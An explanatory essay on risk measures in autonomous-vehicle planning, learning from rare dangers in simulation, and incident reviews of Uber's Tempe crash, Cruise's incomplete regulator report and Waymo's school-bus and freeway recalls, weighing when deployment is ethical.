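Suppose a car approaches a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, and the next few seconds could go in 100 equally likely ways. If the car keeps its speed, it hits a pedestrian in one case, with a harm of 80 on a scale of 100, and nothing happens in the other 99. If it slows down a little, the driver behind bumps into it in nine cases, with a harm of 8 each, and in one case it hits the pedestrian more gently, with a harm of 20. If it brakes hard, it never reaches the pedestrian, but the driver behind hits it in ten cases, with a harm of 12 each.

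| What the car does | Expected risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.80 | 16.0 | 80 |
| Slows a little | 0.92 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Brakes hard | 1.20 | 12.0 | 12 |

For slowing a little, the worst five cases have harms of 20, 8, 8, 8 and 8, which average 10.4. Each measure leads to a different action. The choice also determines who gets hurt, since keeping speed puts all the harm on the pedestrian and braking hard puts it on the people in the two cars. Expected risk treats one terrible injury like many slight ones with the same total harm. Considering only the worst case would make the car brake for every parked van. CVaR is an attractive compromise, but somebody still has to choose what percentage of the worst outcomes to average. At 100%, CVaR equals expected risk, and at 1% in this example, it equals the worst case.

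### How the measure changes the winner

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds these measures to rulebooks, which rank a car's rules by priority. Each rule gets its own risk measure $\rho$ and a limit $\gamma$, and a trajectory $\tau$ breaks the rule only by the amount above the limit:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

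The limit stops a high-priority rule from deciding everything. If two trajectories are both below the limit, the car treats them as equally good under that rule and compares them under the next one.

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Its rules, in order of importance, are to avoid hitting them, to stay in lane, and then to keep traffic moving and the passenger comfortable. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop, or move over by a metre without slowing.

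Unlike the recorded traffic in most planner tests, these pedestrians react to the car. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps out whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance that somebody crosses if it slows at all, and a 1% chance that somebody crosses only if it brakes hard. The score for a collision is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking. Gentle braking makes a collision less violent but ten times as likely, so the expected score rises from 0.225 to 1.75.

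The table applies the paper's definitions to several measures and limits, with no tolerance for leaving the lane.

| Measure of collision risk | Limit | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | Keep speed |
| Expected risk | 0.5 | Keep speed |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 200 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 0 | Brake to a stop |

In the last row, moving over is better than braking if the lane rule tolerates a metre. Any of the four trajectories can therefore come out best, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that none is best in general. The limit matters as much as the measure, since the worst case appears twice in the table with a different best trajectory each time.

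The result can also depend on a probability that nobody knows precisely. If the chance that somebody steps out regardless were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the value at risk for keeping speed would rise from 0 to 225, and a different option would win in the first row. A fleet would need many thousands of similar encounters to tell these probabilities apart.

In the example, moving over also looks safer than it is because the collision rule covers only pedestrians. A footnote mentions a Tesla in Romania that hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road. Existing methods for finding the best trajectory under a rulebook work only with expected risk, so a car that used CVaR would need new methods or would have to compare a short list of candidate trajectories.

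### Learning more from rare danger

A system that learns by trial and error has a related problem, because nearly everything it experiences is uneventful. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving policy called EthicAR on 1,300 recorded American traffic scenes in a simulator. Training rewards the policy for progress, speed and smoothness, and separately requires it to keep a total ethical cost below a limit. The cost calculation uses the Munich planner's formulas for average risk, equality and the greatest possible harm.

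During training, the program stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them. Li and Okhrin noticed that the ethical cost was close to zero in most of these, with occasional spikes, so ordinary sampling would seldom pick a dangerous moment. They used prioritised replay, which picks experiences in proportion to how wrong the program's prediction was:

$$P_i = \frac{p_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,a}}, \qquad p_i = w_r|\delta_{r,i}| + w_c|\delta_{c,i}|$$

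Here $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the errors in predicting reward and ethical cost. The weights shift towards whichever error is larger, and $a$ sets how strongly priority affects sampling. If 10 of 1,000 stored moments are dangerous and the program's errors on them are 20 times as large as on the rest, then with $a$ at 1 they make up 17% of the samples instead of 1%. The program also reduces the effect of each over-sampled moment, so that its estimates don't overstate how common danger is.

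The researchers tested the policy on 75 new scenes and compared it with versions that lacked one component. The table shows average risks under the strictest cost limit, except for the first two policies, which had no such limit.

| Policy | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a simple penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
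| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| EthicAR, counting only its own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Prioritised replay more than halved the risk to others, except with the loosest limit, where it reduced the risk from 0.134 to 0.099. EthicAR was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish version, except with the loosest limit. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that considerate driving protects everyone, which is plausible because the distance a car keeps from others also protects its own passengers.

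In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The policy with only ordinary rewards tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. Both policies shared the ordinary rewards, which penalised hitting a cyclist more heavily than hitting a vehicle. The ethical cost gave cyclists no extra weight.

The results are promising, but the test was easy in some respects. The risk scores use the same formulas as the policy's training, and they varied between scenes by about as much as their average. The policy got everyone's position from the simulator, so it never faced a child whom the detector had missed. The researchers calculated the ethical cost from the pedestrians' and cyclists' real future paths with some noise added, which is better information than a car on the street would have. Replay can only repeat dangers that have already occurred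 in the recordings or the simulator.

### Building scenes that nobody has recorded

Developers create additional rare scenes in simulation. The simplest method is to alter a recording, for example by adding rain or making a pedestrian step out half a second earlier. Another is to reconstruct a real crash and replace one of the drivers with the driving system. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful because the fleet hasn't yet driven enough miles to provide evidence about deaths, but they come from Waymo's own simulator and cover only the kinds of mistakes that human drivers make.

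Engineers can also make a rare event more common in simulation, then correct the results for the added frequency. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 passes, and engineers raise that to once in 100. In 10,000 simulated passes, the child appears about 100 times, and the car hits her five times. Because the event was a thousand times too frequent, each hit counts as a thousandth of a hit, so the estimated chance of hitting a child is one in 2 million passes. On real streets, the company would need about 10 million passes to see five collisions. But the estimate relies on an assumed frequency that simulation can't check. If children actually run out once in 20,000 passes, the true danger is five times higher.

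In adversarial testing, a search program changes a scene step by step, for example by delaying a pedestrian, dimming the lights and moving a van, until some combination causes a collision. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often they would matter in real traffic. Some of the failures also involve pedestrians behaving in ways no real person would, so engineers have to decide which failures count.

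All of these methods depend on what somebody put into the simulator. Companies can test many scenarios by following *Behavioral Safety Assessment* methods and industry standards, but a scenario library in which every pedestrian is an adult on foot will contain no rare events involving wheelchairs, even if it holds millions of variations. Such omissions can introduce moral bias without any change to the planner or its weights.

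Engineers can't simulate situations that nobody has thought of, but statistics can roughly estimate how often a fleet will meet kinds of events it hasn't recorded. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that the chance of the next observation being a new type is approximately the share of past observations whose type was seen only once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 120 were the only one of their kind, about 1.2% of future unusual events will be of a kind it has never met. The estimate can't predict what those events will be or whom they will hurt. It also assumes that the future resembles the past, which fails when the fleet moves to a city with snow.

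A car therefore needs a sensible response to situations it doesn't recognise. It usually slows down or stops, which doesn't require anyone to have described the danger in advance. But stopping can be dangerous too. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and found that other drivers had caused most of them. When a Waymo car did seem to have made a mistake, it had nearly always been too cautious, for example by stopping in a motorway lane.

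## Incident reports: unethical deployment of driving systems

A company whose fleet is safer than human drivers on average can still wrong people by ignoring a danger it knows about, misleading regulators, or testing an unfinished system on people who get nothing in return. Incident reports sometimes reveal this conduct, which crash totals don't show.

Four tests help judge whether a deployment is unethical. The first is whether the company had dealt with the dangers it knew about or could have discovered with reasonable care. The second is whether it was honest with regulators and the public. The third is whether the people who bear the risk are also those who gain. Passengers choose to ride and the company earns the fare, but a pedestrian does neither. The fourth is whether someone with the power to change the system has to answer for the harm, for example by paying, losing a permit or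 facing prosecution. A company can fail these tests without a crash or have a crash despite passing them all.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such crashes without assigning blame. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

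| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
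| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Uber's car therefore gave jaywalkers less protection, apparently without anyone having decided that it should. Kriebitz and colleagues want the state to make that choice.

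At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 72 km/h. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected an emergency, which triggered a rule called action suppression. The car delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, without warning her. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, and with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

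This second rule is a bad moral choice because it treats all collisions as equally harmful, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow impact than a fast one. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, without the delay or the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. A planner with even a crude harm model would have counted that lower speed in favour of braking.

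A test car is unfinished by definition, so its readiness should be judged mostly by its safeguards. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked what they were doing, though it had the means to. On the evening of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. This ranking is a little misleading, because Uber had built a system that relied on one bored person to notice its mistakes within seconds.

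Regulators asked Uber few questions that would have tested its honesty, because Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars and companies' safety reports to the federal government were voluntary. The people of Tempe bore the risk of an experiment whose benefits lay years ahead. An Arizona county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber said that it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety." It made several changes, most of which it could have made before the crash. It brought back the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking, and it changed the software to keep a person's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking can only soften a collision.

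### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than six metres.

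Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a collision, and engineers might not have foreseen a person trapped under the car. If they didn't, the crash is weak evidence that Cruise was careless. Cruise's internal warnings about children, which The Intercept published, are better evidence of whether its cars were ready because they show what the company already knew.

Cruise's conduct the next day was a clearer failure. In the morning, its employees described the crash on a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and left out the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part didn't play. In the afternoon, Cruise filed a report that had to describe events after the crash, and again left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written account, even in a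 further report ten days after the crash.

A regulator shouldn't have to find the most important fact for itself, even when the company hands over the video. Cruise later accepted responsibility for the criminal charge of filing a false record to influence the investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. It also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) adds that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million over its incomplete reports.

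Two million dollars is very little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise more. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations within about three weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. In its favour, Cruise published the findings of its own investigation, and the employees it held responsible no longer work there.

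### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while the buses were still signalling. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles were about to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move.

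Two reasonable rules conflicted, and the planner followed the wrong one. It would have needed a ranking, as in a rulebook, that put staying stopped for the children above making way for the bus. The case also shows that a company can't assess readiness just once, since the blocking feature had caused no such trouble until an update to another part of the software.

Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, before announcing the recall, and said it believed they now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November after Waymo's software updates. The district had recorded 19 violations by then, one of them while a student was crossing in front of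 the car. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a later incident, though its facts are preliminary. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past. This endangered the children without saving any passenger time. The driving system had been right to stop and the mistake was the assistant's, so any assessment of whether a fleet is ready has to include the staff who advise the cars.

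Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another such incident on 25 March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If that is right, a later change may have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human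 drivers.

The NTSB has not yet published its conclusions. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until early 2028.

Federal investigators are also examining a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The NTSB says the child reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. That may be true of a driver already going 27 km/h, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which the model doesn't cover.

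### Closed lanes

Waymo's freeway incidents are harder to excuse, because the company had already recalled its cars for the same danger. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after cars entered closed construction zones. NHTSA's recall notice warned that a car might enter one and "continue driving at speed." Waymo later resumed the rides, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

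One of Waymo's cars also tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety." *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

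Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", pointed out that nobody was hurt, and suspended its driverless freeway service in other states too. Two recalls reported on 30 November each cover all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed lanes, and the other concerns cars failing to stay stopped when police signal by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the second.

The lack of injuries does not show that the danger was small. By the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to fatal crashes, 11 incidents without a collision are compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24% in each. Most of that danger fell on road workers, who gain nothing from a passenger's faster trip. Accountability worked better here than in Tempe because California acted within a week of the incidents on 5 and 6 November, before anyone was hurt, and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone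 wrong.

### Cars without a steering wheel

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, some of which were written for vehicles with a human driver. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated whether it complied. In August 2025, the agency granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads and closed the investigation.

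Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, and it too has come under federal investigation over the safety standards. Whether a company seeks an exemption matters mainly for honesty and accountability. A company that applies for one must tell the regulator which rules its vehicle doesn't meet, and the regulator can attach conditions in advance. A company that sells or runs such a car without an exemption asserts that the car complies, and the government checks afterwards. Neither route shows whether the car drives well, since a car could break a rule about brake pedals and still be excellent at detecting children, or meet every rule for its body and equipment and still drive past stopped school buses.

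### What one case can prove

On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car collided with a motorcycle on the Old Kent Road in London. Many people on social media treated a photograph of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. When O'Malley asked Waymo about the collision for *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (2026), the company said that one of its staff had been driving manually and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards. O'Malley adds that the car had been driving itself until the human took over in a queue of traffic. If a human was driving at the time of the collision, it isn't evidence about the driving system. This account rests on Waymo's word, but the company says it is cooperating with the local authorities, who can check the car's records.

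Even when the software is driving, one case can't show how often something happens. Six vehicles, including one Waymo, passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and humans presumably drove the other five. To compare Waymo with human drivers, investigators need to know how many stopped buses each encountered. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars encountered 10,000 and illegally passed 20, while humans illegally passed 1% of theirs, Waymo's rate would be one-fifth of the human rate. Waymo hasn't released enough data for anyone else to calculate the real rates.

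One incident can prove more about driving software than about human drivers, because thousands of cars can run the same program. When Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for passing school buses, it estimated in the recall notice that 100% of them had the defect. After a single crash in Tempe, investigators could establish that every Uber car running the same software would discard a pedestrian's tracking history and delay its braking.

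Individual incidents are also the best evidence of what a company knew and said. Crash rates could not have revealed that Cruise's report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But investigators look mostly at incidents that caused harm or made the news, so a careless but lucky company may never attract attention.

### Deciding when to deploy

Koopman argues that the decision to put a car on public roads matters more ethically than what the car would do in a crash dilemma. Dilemmas are rare, and a rule about which pedestrian to spare doesn't help if the car can't reliably recognise pedestrians. The company has to decide before anyone has enough evidence of safety, often under pressure from investors or competitors to hurry. Other people bear much of the risk if the company is wrong. He therefore wants people to focus more on who makes the decision and what evidence they base it on.

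The cases support him, since none of the cars had to choose between victims. Uber's car could have stopped, Cruise's only had to stay where it was, and Waymo's only had to wait for a bus. Still, deploying a car also means deploying its moral rules. Uber's rule against braking merely to soften a collision was in the software before the drive began, and an engineer who had worked through a few unavoidable crashes on paper might have questioned it.

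In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), of Delft University of Technology, compared the academic literature with reports by companies that held Californian permits to test self-driving cars. Both prioritised safety, but trolley cases dominated the academic debate about ethics, while the companies' reports didn't discuss them directly. The companies seemed to aim for designs that limited their legal liability by following traffic rules, avoiding collisions and helping investigators work quickly. This fits Koopman's view of what matters, but companies write such reports partly to reassure regulators and customers, and Cruise also presented itself as putting safety first.

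The main counterargument is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, 2017) compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions tested, partly because cars in the model improve with experience on the road. Under some assumptions, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

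The argument that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths depends on the cars being safer than human drivers. Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year, so a five-year delay leads to 2,000 more deaths. If they are 10% more dangerous, launching five years early leads to 2,000 more deaths instead. A company with a new system can't yet tell from its record on deaths whether its cars are safer, and it has a financial reason to believe they are. Uber could not reasonably use this argument in 2018, because its system still needed a human to take over when it failed.

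Waymo's claim is much stronger. At the injury rates in its own comparison, replacing its cars with average human drivers for a year would lead to about 645 more injury crashes over the same distance. The true number would be lower, since robotaxis drive some of those miles empty and some passengers would otherwise walk or take a train. O'Malley overstates this when he writes that "nobody is dying or getting hurt", because Waymo's own figures include injury crashes, regardless of who caused them. But he is right that keeping safer cars off the road also leads to people getting hurt, even though nobody can identify them.

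The argument therefore counts heavily against banning a fleet with a record like Waymo's. It gives much less support to running that fleet everywhere at once, because the cars can improve average safety without driving through roadworks. The argument also gives companies a reason to be honest. Cruise's false report helped to take its entire fleet out of service, and if its cars were safer than human drivers, as the company claimed, this also harmed the people they would have spared from crashes. When regulators find a specific fault, they can usually restrict the cars where it matters and leave the rest of the service running, as California did on its freeways. The halt that Austin's schools requested would have kept Waymo from driving near schools for a few hours each day.
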